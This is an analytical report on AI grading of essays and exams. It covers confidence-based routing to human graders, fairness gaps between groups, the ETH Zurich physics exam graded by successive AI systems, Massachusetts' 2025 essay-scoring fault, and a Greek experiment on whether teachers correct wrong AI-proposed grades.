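OpRaise didn't test any confidence signal, but its results show that two of them would have done poorly. One is disagreement between repeated runs of the same model. The researchers had each model mark 100 of the essays again over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%, so using this signal would have sent few essays to a human. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. A higher setting would have produced more variation, but not necessarily on the essays with the wrong marks.

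Flagging essays on which the models disagreed would have sent far more of them to a human. All three models chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays, so a human would have had to mark the other 44%. Many of the marks the models agreed on would still have been wrong. The average of the three marks was in the right class for only 44% of all essays. When all three marks fall in one class, their average does too, so even if every correct average came from the unanimous 56%, at least a fifth of those unanimous essays would have been in the wrong class.

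We don't know whether self-reported confidence would have done better. All three models tended to give marks too close to the middle, so a model might report high confidence even when it marks an excellent essay as good. Sending essays near a class boundary to a human would catch some of these errors. It would catch an essay worth 75 that gets 69, one mark below a first, but would miss the same essay if it got 65, in the middle of the upper-second range.

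The researchers suggest rechecking essays when the human and machine marks differ widely. Like the GRE's check score, this requires a human to mark every essay first. The marks differ most on the best and worst essays, so many of those would go to a second examiner even when the first had marked them correctly.

### How routing can widen the gap between groups

A confidence score can work well for most students and fail for a minority. Suppose a machine grades 1,000 answers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and sends humans the fifth of each group's answers with the lowest confidence scores.

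| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if the machine grades everything | 720 of 800 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Answers sent to humans | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong machine grades among those | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Right among the answers the machine keeps | 624 of 640 (97.5%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 736 of 800 (92%) |
| Right in the end if humans make no mistakes | 784 of 800 (98%) | 152 of 200 (76%) | 936 of 1,000 (93.6%) |

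The confidence score flags most of the errors for group A, but for group B it does no better than picking answers at random. Accuracy on the answers the machine grades alone rises from 86% to 92%, while the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 27.5. Even if humans grade the other answers perfectly, the gap in the final grades is 22 points, wider than before.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in five collections of images and text. Selective classification is the general term for routing by confidence. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping the most confident half of the decisions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst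 group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was most confident where it was wrong.

This happens when a model relies on a clue that usually works. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model that looks for the fluid in X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead. It then confidently misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. In essay grading, length and vocabulary may be similar clues. The models in the Cambridge study gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary, so a strong student who writes briefly and plainly might get a low mark with high confidence.

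Jones and colleagues found that routing improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The researchers who studied handwritten mathematics say that adapting such fairness methods to grading with partial credit is an open problem.

The closest test in education, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), studied a system that predicts whether students will answer their next question correctly, not one that grades. The system withheld predictions at almost the same rate (19–22%) for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. But equal rates don't show that a system is equally accurate for every group, as in the example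 above, where humans get exactly 20% of each group's answers.

Texas found little difference between groups in its engine's agreement with humans, but it used a random sample of all answers, not just those the engine kept. A random audit of the kept answers could reveal a gap if the school breaks the results down by group. In the example, an audit of 200 kept answers would find about 16 errors (8%), about 12 of them among the 40 answers from group B.

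## One physics exam in Zurich, scored by three generations of AI

Handwritten physics answers are harder for a machine to grade than typed ones, because the machine first has to read formulas, sketches and crossed-out lines. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, have graded the same handwritten exam with three successive AI systems, each with its own way of choosing work for human graders.

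Engineering students sat the thermodynamics exam in January 2024. It had four problems, on a reactor, an aircraft engine, a gas under a piston and freeze-drying, with 18 parts in total. Of the 434 students, 252 let the researchers use their work, which came to 3,041 pages. Two teaching assistants graded each problem for the official result, which the machine scores did not affect.

Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, compares the systems from studies published in 2024 and 2025 with a new one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models, instructions and routing rules all changed together, so the comparison is between whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the models.

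### From transcripts to whole exams

*Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) describes the first system, which worked in three stages. The program Mathpix converted the handwriting on the scanned pages into typed text and formulas. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, described in words whatever Mathpix left as a picture, including diagrams. GPT-4-32k then scored the resulting text against the sample solution ten times, and the system averaged the scores.

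The descriptions often lost important information. One student drew the engine's cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy, with the entropy axis labelled S. GPT-4V's description included the suggestion that S "might stand for distance". GPT-4-32k also made bookkeeping errors. When the researchers asked for 22 separate scores on one problem, it often left some out. When they asked for one total, it reported 11.5 for five part scores that added up to 11.

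In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024; journal version 2025), Kortemeyer and Nöhl had GPT-4o transcribe the pages and GPT-4 Turbo grade one part at a time. GPT-4 Turbo graded each rubric item, such as a correct energy balance, ten times, each time giving a percentage of the credit. The computing cost about $7 per exam, roughly what a teaching assistant paid $20 an hour earns for 20 minutes of grading.

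In the 2026 system, GPT-6 Astra works directly from a scan of the student's whole exam, without a transcription stage. It also gets a 25-page document with the questions, worked solutions and rubric. It grades each of 95 criteria once, giving full credit or none. Ordinary software then checks that no criterion is missing and adds up the points.

### Agreement with the teaching assistants

Kortemeyer measures agreement by R², the square of the correlation between the machine's scores and the teaching assistants' scores. R² runs from 0, for no linear relation, to 1, when the scores fall exactly on a straight line. It can be high even when the scores differ; for example, a machine that always gave half the teaching assistants' points would have an R² of 1.

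The table shows R² before any routing. The whole-exam figure for 2025 is for the final version of that study's rubric.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Deriving a mean temperature | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Drawing the engine's cycle | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Calculating a gas's pressure and mass | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

In 2024, the machine's scores for the diagram, worth 8 points, barely rose with the teaching assistants' scores. On the best-fit line, a student who got 0 from the assistants got 1.7 from the machine, and a student who got all 8 got 2.2. In 2026, the line runs from 0.5 to 7.6. Much of the improvement probably came from giving the machine the drawing itself instead of a description, though the study didn't test this separately.

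The machine and the teaching assistants agreed less on the calculation. On the 2026 line, a student who got 0 from the teaching assistants gets 1.1 points from the machine, and one who got the full 5.5 gets 5.4, so the machine mainly scored weak answers too high.

On the whole exam, GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.8 points more than the teaching assistants at every level. The pass mark was 26 points, so a student with 24.5 points from the teaching assistants would typically have passed on the machine's score. Raising the pass mark would correct a constant excess like this, but someone would first have to compare the machine's scores with human ones on that exam.

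Some of the improvement may not be due to a better model. The 2025 rubric had copying errors in two items for the derivation, and the 2026 instructions specified which alternative solutions earn credit and how to treat work that correctly builds on an earlier mistake. The exam and its solution may also have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data. That might help with the physics, but it wouldn't show what a particular student had written.

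### Ten scores for one transcript

The 2024 system based its confidence on the spread of the ten scores, as with the repeated grading of short answers in the previous section. It measured this spread with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. The system graded an exam alone, instead of sending it to a human expert, if the standard deviations of all the parts added up to less than 10 points and the total score was above 1 point. A total of 1 point or less usually meant that the transcription had failed.

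The rule kept 212 of the 252 exams (84.1%) and raised R² only from 0.46 to 0.49. All ten runs graded the same Mathpix transcript, so if Mathpix had garbled a derivation, the same work was missing from every run. The runs then gave similarly low scores, and their agreement made those scores look reliable.

Kortemeyer and colleagues also had GPT-4V transcribe 20 exams five times each, and GPT-4-32k graded each transcript five times. The teaching assistants had given one student 11.5 of 15 points on the first problem. Ten gradings of the Mathpix transcript averaged 12.3, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 25 gradings of the five new transcripts averaged 6.3, with a standard deviation of 3.9. GPT-4V transcribed less reliably than Mathpix, but repeating the transcription made its errors visible in the spread of scores. The method needed too much computing to continue, and on those 20 exams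 a stricter limit on the spread didn't consistently improve agreement.

The machine's pass-or-fail result was more informative. The researchers set a pass mark of 24 for the machine, based on its own scores. Their published rates imply that it passed 94 students, of whom the teaching assistants passed 89, and failed 158, of whom the teaching assistants passed 90. If humans had regraded every exam the machine failed, it would have decided 94 exams alone and wrongly passed five students. A low score could mean poor work or a misread page, but a misread page rarely produces a high score.

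### Scores that don't fit the pattern

The 2025 system compared each score with what one would expect from the student's other work. It used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a student earns credit for an item is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. The software estimates all three from the machine's scores for the whole class.

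Suppose a fairly strong student has an ability of 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. The expected score is then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. If the machine's ten runs average 0.20 of the credit, they differ from the expected score by 0.68, which exceeds a limit of 0.50, so the item goes to a human. If the runs average 0.90, the difference is 0.02 and the machine's decision stands.

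This rule treats unusual work as doubtful. A weak student with an ability of −1 has an expected score of 0.12 on the same item, so if the machine gave full credit for an original, correct solution, that solution would go to a human. The review takes time, but the student loses no marks if the human recognises the solution. A wrong score that matches the student's expected score is a worse problem, because nobody checks it. This would happen if the strong student made a mistake and the machine still gave 0.90.

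The rule can also miss a mistake that the machine makes on everyone's work. If the machine wrongly gives the whole class 0 on an item, the estimated difficulty rises until 0 is the expected score. The copying errors in the 2025 rubric did not clearly show up in the differences between actual and expected scores, perhaps because few students attempted those parts.

Kortemeyer and Nöhl tried several rules for what the machine could decide alone.

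| Decisions left to the machine | Coverage | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.43 |
| Credit or no credit, if the difference is below 0.5 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Credit only, if the difference is below 0.5 | 50% | 0.91 |
| Credit only, if all ten runs give full marks and the difference is below 0.9 | 21% | 0.96 |

The second and third rules differ only in who may refuse credit. Under the third, a human has to confirm every zero, and R² rises from 0.72 to 0.91. The last rule hardly uses the expected pattern, because a difference above 0.9 is rare. It is strict because it requires full marks in all ten runs. The researchers also found that changing the limit on the difference over a wide range had little effect. The item-response pattern therefore seems to have contributed less than the simple rule that only people may refuse credit.

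The R² values overstate how well the credit-only rules work. The machine gives full credit for every item it keeps, so its subtotal is the number of points on those items. Kortemeyer points out that if the teaching assistants gave credit for exactly half of the kept one-point items in every exam, R² would be 1 even though half the machine's decisions were wrong. The actual results were far better than that, but at 50% coverage the machine gave over 3 points more than the teaching assistants did for the same items.

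The 2025 analysis also left out every part on which the machine gave only zeros, on the assumption that the student had skipped it. Students in Zurich often skip parts because they can pass without them, but the teaching assistants had given some credit on 43% of the parts left out. If a university made the same assumption in a real exam, it would deny students credit without anyone looking at their work. Someone has to check these parts, and the coverage figures in the table don't include that effort.

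In early 2026, *When AI Gets an A* (Babayeva, Widenhorn and Kortemeyer) announced a plan to use the method in real exams. The machine would accept only decisions that met strict thresholds. Students could veto its grading of any part, and a teaching assistant would then grade that part. In the paper's tests, fewer than 2% of the credits the machine accepted were wrong. But the veto may add little protection. If the machine only decides to give credit, all its mistakes favor the student, and few students would veto those.

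### Flags written by the model

In the 2026 system, GPT-6 Astra itself flags parts for human review and gives reasons, such as illegible writing, two conflicting final answers, a page that seems to be missing, or a rubric that leaves the credit unclear. A flag on any criterion sends the whole part to a human, and a flag not tied to a particular part sends the whole exam. Answers that are blank or clearly wrong don't need a flag.

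Kortemeyer calculated coverage using the 85 items of the older rubric, which gives 21,420 scoring judgments for 252 exams. With the flags, the machine graded 13,453 of them (62.8%) alone. R² for the exam totals rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

| Problem | R², all parts | Coverage | R², kept parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 0.93 | 68.1% | 0.96 |
| Aircraft engine | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.97 |
| Gas under a piston | 0.90 | 63.7% | 0.97 |
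| Freeze-drying | 0.92 | 71.7% | 0.96 |

GPT-6 Astra flagged the most work on the aircraft engine problem, where it agreed least with the teaching assistants. This suggests that the flags identify difficult work.

But R² can rise after filtering even if the flags are useless, because the machine is left with more work from some students than from others. Suppose three students each deserve 60% of the points, and random flags leave the machine with 10, 30 and 50 points' worth of their work. The correct subtotals are 6, 18 and 30. If the machine gives 8, 16 and 32, it is off by 2 points every time, but R² is 0.96. On the full exam, all three students deserve the same total, so errors of 2 points would be the only differences between their scores.

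The flags also missed most of the machine's excess points. The fitted lines imply that GPT-6 Astra gave about 1.8 points more than the teaching assistants on the full exam and about 1.4 points more on the parts it kept. So the kept parts accounted for 63% of the judgments but nearly four-fifths of the excess.

A model can only flag a difficulty that it detects. Mathpix tended to read a German handwritten 1 as a 7, and if GPT-6 Astra makes a mistake like that without detecting a problem, it won't flag it. The flags also have no threshold that a university could adjust to have the machine grade 80% of the work, or only 40%, and the university doesn't know exactly what criteria the model applies.

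### Why 62.8% of judgments is not 62.8% of the time

Coverage counts every judgment equally, but checking a small feature of a diagram can take longer than checking a number. If flagged judgments take twice as long as the others, the saving in grading time is 46%.

A teaching assistant also has to read the work around a flagged part to understand it, and could use the same reading to grade the other parts. Over a third of the judgments were flagged, so few exams are likely to have no flags, and someone would still have to open nearly every one. Kortemeyer didn't time any human graders and warns against treating coverage as time saved.

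Preparing the exams for grading also takes time. For the 2024 study, the researchers sorted pages, turned some the right way up and removed printed letterheads, because students had brought their own paper. They recommended that universities hand out plain sheets with a standard header. Full-page scans may make some of this work unnecessary, but the 2026 study doesn't report how long preparation took.

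Agreement on totals can also hide disagreement on individual criteria. Kortemeyer gives the example of a part with four one-point criteria. If the teaching assistants give credit for the first two and the machine for the last two, both award 2 points but disagree on every criterion. The student's grade would be unaffected, but feedback based on the machine's decisions would be wrong throughout.

No independent expert regraded the answers on which the machine and the teaching assistants disagreed. Some of these disagreements may be machine errors, some human errors and some reasonable differences over partial credit. The study also doesn't report how closely two teaching assistants grading separately would have agreed, so readers can't tell whether an R² of 0.94 is better or worse than a second human would achieve.

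### Other exams from 2026

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) does include that comparison, for a computer vision exam in which 570 students wrote code. Two humans graded each exam independently, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 1.64 points from the average of the two. Comparing a machine with the average of two people favors the machine, as with the TOEFL engine, but the model also did better than a single human grader in a fairer test.

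In the same study, a short passage telling the model to be harsh pushed 14 of 17 open models out of the usable range. The passage included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". Three of the models then awarded almost no points, averaging at most 0.56 out of 35. Neither repeated grading nor an item-response model would reliably reveal such a failure.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the marks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the course's teacher gave to a handwritten computer graphics exam, which corresponds to the R² of 0.94 in Zurich. Students had written their answers in a mix of Arabic and English. The model gave 0.68 marks too many out of 20 on average and was least reliable on drawings. The comparison covered only 20 exam papers and one human grader.

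Recent models don't always grade well, though. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, six models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded 28 discrete mathematics exams. The highest correlation with the human totals was 0.58, an R² of about 0.34. More lenient instructions brought every model's scores closer to the human ones, but lowered the top model's correlation from 0.58 to 0.34.

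### Fewer errors, but where?

GPT-6 Astra without routing reached a higher R² on the Zurich exam than GPT-4 Turbo did with humans making half of the decisions. Better grading has therefore improved accuracy more than better routing has. Another ETH study, which AlGhamdi describes, suggests the same. GPT-5 graded a calculus exam with an R² of 0.85 before routing. An item-response filter raised this to 0.95 but left about 70% of the items to humans. GPT-4 Turbo had needed to leave 79% to humans for a similar result on the thermodynamics exam, so a much better grader reduced the human share only slightly. This comparison is loose because the exams and settings differ.

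As machine errors become rarer, each one takes more human work to find unless the routing signal improves too. Suppose a system sends 370 of 1,000 judgments to humans, and these include 60% of the machine's errors. If the machine makes 300 errors, the humans find 180, or about one for every two judgments they review. If it makes 50, they find 30, or about one for every twelve.

Human review also adds less. The opening section assumes that a wrong grade costs ten times as much as a human grade, so routing is worthwhile only if humans are over 10 percentage points more accurate than the machine on the routed work. Teaching assistants who are right 92% of the time easily meet that condition if the machine is right on 60% of the flagged judgments, but not if it is right on 85%. Kortemeyer reports agreement for all the work and for the kept parts, but not for the flagged parts alone, so we can't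 tell from the study whether sending 37% of the judgments to humans was worthwhile.

The reasons GPT-6 Astra gives for its flags could make the human work more efficient, because different problems need different responses. Someone has to look at each illegible page. But if the model flags 40 answers because the rubric doesn't specify whether a correct result without a derivation earns the point, the instructor can clarify the rubric once and the machine can regrade all 40.

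## Massachusetts, 2025: wrong essay scores that the checks missed

Massachusetts uses a scoring engine to grade the essays in its state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). In 2025, a technical fault gave about 1,400 essays the wrong scores. People were also reading a tenth of the essays, but the state learned of the problem from a school.

The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs the tests. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an essay can earn up to 7 points in grades 3 to 5 and up to 8 in later grades. In grades 3 to 8, the engine gives the first score and humans give a "read-behind" score on 10% of essays. In grade 10, the engine and a human each score every essay. As commissioner, Riley (2018) presented the idea of machine scoring to the state's education board in *Preliminary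 Information on Automated Test Scoring*. The main attraction was faster results, with possible savings later.

### From three essays to 1,400

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, gives the fullest account. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the students' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, discussed three essays with Boston.com. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6.

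After DESE learned of the problem, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE said that the score distributions of randomly selected batches were also rechecked, and that the issue was resolved by early August. After the television station NBC10 reported the fault, DESE confirmed that it had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts.

DESE described this as an average of one or two students per affected district, which doesn't fit its own totals. 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten per district, and no student writes more than two essays that count. The 750,000 may also include tenth-grade essays, which always have a human score.

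Only the zero is clearly a serious error. Any two scorers often differ by one or two points, as the Texas figures show, so the other two Lowell essays may have had nothing to do with the fault. The newsletter ClassCloud reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine took points off students who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. If so, that would be a lasting feature of how the engine scores, whereas DESE called the fault a "temporary technical issue". DESE didn't explain the cause any further in its statement to Boston.com.

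### Which essays did people read?

Rhode Island licenses the same tests from Massachusetts, and the same scorers grade both states' answers in a single pool. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education, 2026) therefore shows in detail how the scoring worked, and it says the procedures were identical in Massachusetts unless otherwise noted. Its scoring chapter doesn't mention the fault.

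The engine, Project Essay Grade, belongs to Cognia's subcontractor Measurement Incorporated. Like the Texas engine, it isn't a chatbot. It calculates about 850 measures of an essay, from word count to the smoothness of transitions, and combines them using a separate model for each question and each of the two parts of the score. The models learn from field-test essays that humans have scored; the target is 2,000 essays per question.

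The software then decides who gives the final score:

| What the software finds | What happens to the essay |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the essay field | It gets the code "blank" and no human reads it |
| Mostly copied text, too little English, or an off-topic answer | An expert scorer reads it |
| Over 30,000 characters, strange characters, a time-out or a system error | A human scores it |
| An ordinary essay in the lowest 10% for confidence | An expert scorer gives the final score |
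| Any other ordinary essay | The engine's score stands |

DESE told Boston.com that humans score 10% of essays to compare their scores with the engine's, which sounds like a random audit. But according to the Rhode Island report, humans scored the 10% on which the engine was least confident, and this design produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. The Rhode Island report is more likely to be right, because Cognia, which ran the scoring, prepared it and gave the routing rules in detail. If it is right, Massachusetts routed essays to humans in grades 3 to 8 but did not randomly audit those the engine scored alone.

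Under the rules in the table, there are two ways a good essay could get no points without a human reading it. The engine could give it a zero with enough confidence for the score to stand, or the software could lose the text and treat the essay as blank. Lost text fits the words "temporary technical issue" better, since a badly trained model would make the same mistake every day. The tests also moved to new platforms for testing, scoring and reporting in 2025. But no source says that lost text or the new platforms caused the fault.

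Tests of the engine before the exam were unlikely to reveal the problem. Measurement Incorporated checked each model on about 300 essays it hadn't used for training. The fault affected about one essay in 536, so a set of 300 would on average contain fewer than one affected essay. If the fault arose only during live scoring, these tests couldn't have revealed it.

### What a random audit would have shown

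If DESE's description is right and humans read a random 10% of the 750,000 essays, they would have read 75,000, including about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. Those 140 would hardly have changed the overall result.

The 1,400 faulty essays were 0.19% of the 750,000 total, so they could lower exact agreement between the engine and humans by at most 0.19 percentage points. If agreement was normally 70%, it would fall to 69.87%. With 75,000 human readings, chance alone can move the figure by about 0.3 points in either direction. The human readers would also disagree with the engine on about 22,500 ordinary essays, so the 140 faulty ones would be easy to overlook.

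QWK is more sensitive because it penalizes a six-point miss 36 times as much as a one-point miss. Suppose 30% of essay scores are normally off by one point and the penalty expected by chance is 5 per essay. QWK is then 1 − 0.30/5 = 0.94. If all the faulty essays missed by six points, the average penalty would rise to 0.37 and QWK would fall to 0.93, which would still look excellent.

Auditors can detect the same 140 errors if they look at the right group of essays. The table is again based on an assumed normal agreement rate of 70%. The second row covers the case where the fault affected only one question, answered by 75,000 students, and the third covers the case where it affected only the 10,000 essays scored during a short period.

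| Group | Essays in the audit | Faulty essays among them | Agreement | Variation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essays | 75,000 | 140 | 69.9% | ±0.3 points |
| One question | 7,500 | 140 | 68.7% | ±1.0 points |
| One short period | 1,000 | 140 | 60.2% | ±2.8 points |

A drop of almost ten points would be hard to miss. DESE called the issue temporary, so sorting the audit by time of scoring might have exposed it, though DESE hasn't said how long it lasted or which questions it affected. Texas could sort its random sample the same way.

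An even simpler check is to list the largest disagreements between engine and human scores each day. A working engine should almost never give 0 to an essay that a human scores at 5 or more. If a third of the faulty essays were like the Lowell zero, the audit would contain about 47 such cases, and someone reading the list would probably notice them within days, without any extra human grading.

### Estimating errors and finding them

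A random audit can estimate the number of errors, but it doesn't find most of them. If the auditors recognised all 140 faulty scores in their sample, they could estimate that the exam contained about 1,400, with a likely range of 1,170 to 1,630. They could correct those 140, but the other 1,260 would remain until someone traced the cause and searched for every essay it had affected.

Routing is meant to find individual errors instead, but it can't show how many remain among the other essays, because the routed essays are chosen for being unusual. It also works only if the error triggers a signal, such as a low confidence score. An essay with lost text would not get a confidence score, because the software would code it as blank before the engine could score it.

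A school system therefore needs both. Even a small audit of about 1,600 random essays would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays. But a person would still have to recognise the fault among hundreds of ordinary disagreements by looking at the individual essays with the largest score gaps.

Software can also search all 750,000 essays for scores that make little sense:

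- a "blank" code on an essay for which the testing platform recorded text
- a zero on an essay of several paragraphs
- a zero from a student who did very well on the reading questions or on the other essay
- a sudden rise in zeros at one school compared with earlier years

Texas sends very short essays with surprisingly high scores to an expert. A similar rule for long essays with a zero would have caught the Lowell essay if it was of normal length. Some long essays deserve a zero because they are off topic, so a human has to read the essays the rule flags. The rule would also miss moderate errors, such as a 3 on an essay that deserves a 5.

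Comparing schools reveals scoring errors only if they cluster in the same school. In a grade of 60 students, one essay wrongly scored 0 instead of 6 lowers the school's average by 0.1 points, far too little to notice, while ten such errors lower it by a full point. With almost ten faulty essays per district, many schools probably had only one or two.

### Teachers who know the students

The Lowell teacher knew what the student could normally write, and could see both the essay and the score. DESE gives schools their students' essays on questions it releases after the test, along with preliminary scores.

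Each teacher sees few essays, but many teachers have a chance to notice a widespread fault. If teachers noticed and reported only 1% of wrongly scored essays, 1,400 such essays would produce about 14 reports, and the chance of no report would be less than one in a million. With only 20 such essays, the chance of at least one report would be 18%. One report can be enough for the contractor to look for the cause and correct scores that no teacher questioned.

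As with the Dallas appeals in Texas, such reports can't measure the engine's accuracy, because teachers don't pick essays at random. Students whose teachers have no time to check the essays are less protected from wrong scores. Of the 145 affected districts, Boston.com's account names only Lowell as having reported the problem.

The official procedure for reporting errors wasn't well suited to this one either. DESE credited its "discrepancy period", when districts can report problems in the preliminary results. But DESE's 2025 schedule set that period for August 6 to 11, about three weeks after the teacher spoke up, and ruled out reviewing later reports. DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), a set of training slides, lists what districts can report with the online tool: wrong student ID numbers, special accommodations, reasons for missing the test, and duplicate records. Doubtful essay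 scores aren't on the list, so a teacher who follows those instructions might reasonably conclude that there is no way to question one.

### Machine scoring after the fault

Massachusetts still scores essays by machine. DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, last updated in November 2026, describes the same combination of machine and human scoring as before, including human checks on "a percentage" of answers. None of the headings in DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026 mentions a change to essay scoring. Cognia or its subcontractor may have repaired the software and added checks, but DESE hasn't described either in these documents.

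Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans score 10% of essays might not be enough for such important tests. A larger share wouldn't necessarily have helped. If humans had read a random 20%, they would have seen 280 faulty essays instead of 140, but those essays would still have lowered overall agreement by about 0.1 percentage points. The extra 75,000 readings would have been less useful than a daily list of the largest disagreements.

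In 2026, DESE began giving each school and district its average score on every question, and in August it opened an online portal for families. The averages could reveal a fault that affects many students at one school, but not one essay wrongly given a zero. To find that, a parent or teacher has to see the essay as well as the score.

From spring 2027, the tests for grades 3 to 5 will have two "extended responses" of a paragraph or two instead of essays, and the tests for grades 6 to 8 will have one essay and one extended response. DESE's *MCAS 2027 Grades 3–8 ELA Test Design Changes* (2026) says a main goal is to shorten the tests, which teachers had asked for, and doesn't connect the change to the scoring fault. The engine will score the extended responses too, and humans will check some of them. But DESE won't release individual students' extended responses, only a set of samples, so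 an elementary school teacher who doubts a score will no longer be able to compare it with what the student wrote.

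## An experiment in Greece: do teachers correct a wrong grade from an AI?

A teacher caught the scoring fault in Massachusetts, and grading systems like Stockholm's rely on teachers to catch wrong grades routinely. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers catch them. They asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to regrade a piece of student work that already had a wrong grade. They told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

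### One exercise with a wrong grade

The researchers recruited teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. The median teacher took 7.2 minutes. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list stating whether each answer was correct. The proposed grade was always 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct.

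A computer randomly assigned each teacher the harsh or lenient version and the human or AI label. No AI had graded the work. Within each subject and version, only the label differed, so the experiment measures how teachers respond to being told that a grade comes from an AI.

The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The outcome is how many points that grade is from the fair one. A teacher who gives 6 to work worth 8 is 2 points off, and one who leaves the 5 in place is 3 points off.

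| Version | Label | Average distance from the fair grade | Share of the 3-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | Human | 1.39 | 46% |
| Harsh | AI | 1.59 | 53% |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | Human | 1.94 | 65% |
| Lenient | AI | 1.82 | 61% |

These averages come from the paper's text; its results table gives values lower by about 0.01 or less.

### How much the AI label added

In the harsh version, teachers ended up 0.20 points further from the fair grade under the AI label, an increase of 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The regression puts the difference at 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and the adjustment is meant to remove differences that remain by chance. Both figures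 estimate the same effect, and the interval includes the unadjusted difference of 0.20 points.

Neither percentage is a share of teachers, because the outcome measures how far their grades were from 8, not how many of them corrected the 5. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* nevertheless states that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction". An average distance of 1.39 could mean that 46% of teachers left the 5 in place and the rest gave 8, or that everyone gave about 6.6. In the first case, the AI label would have led another 7 to 10 teachers in every 100 to leave the 5 unchanged.

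In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. After adjustment, teachers' grades were an estimated 0.11 points closer to the fair grade under the AI label, but the interval runs from 0.63 points closer to 0.41 points further away. So the experiment can't rule out that the AI label also weakened the correction of lenient errors, even by as much as it did for harsh ones.

The claim that harsh and lenient errors differ rests on a model that combines both versions, in which Goulas and colleagues found that the label's two effects differed significantly. The separate results support the claim less strongly. The two estimated effects differ by 0.41, but their standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.27, so the difference would not be significant if the estimates were independent.

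### Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI

Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh grade still ended up 1.39 points from the fair one, even though they could work it out from a list of five items. This gap was five to seven times the 0.20 to 0.30 points that the AI label added. In the lenient version, teachers corrected even less of the error under both labels. Anchoring on a proposed grade, whoever proposed it, was probably a bigger problem than automation bias.

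The experiment can't measure anchoring exactly, because no group graded the work without seeing a proposed grade. Some teachers might have given 7 instead of 8 anyway, for example because they considered the wrong answer a serious mistake. A grade of 5 is also the middle of the scale, so a teacher who chose it out of inattention looks the same as one who followed the proposal. The effect of the AI label held up when the researchers moved the fair grade by a point in either direction, but this doesn't show what grades teachers would have given without a proposal.

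Even so, the results give reason not to assume that reviewed grades are correct. In the opening section's example, the machine got 720 of the 3,000 routed answers wrong. If reviewers fully corrected half of those and left all the right grades alone, the exam's overall accuracy would be 93.6%, compared with 94.8% when humans graded the routed answers independently and got 92% right. Texas avoids this problem by having its scorers grade without seeing the machine's grades.

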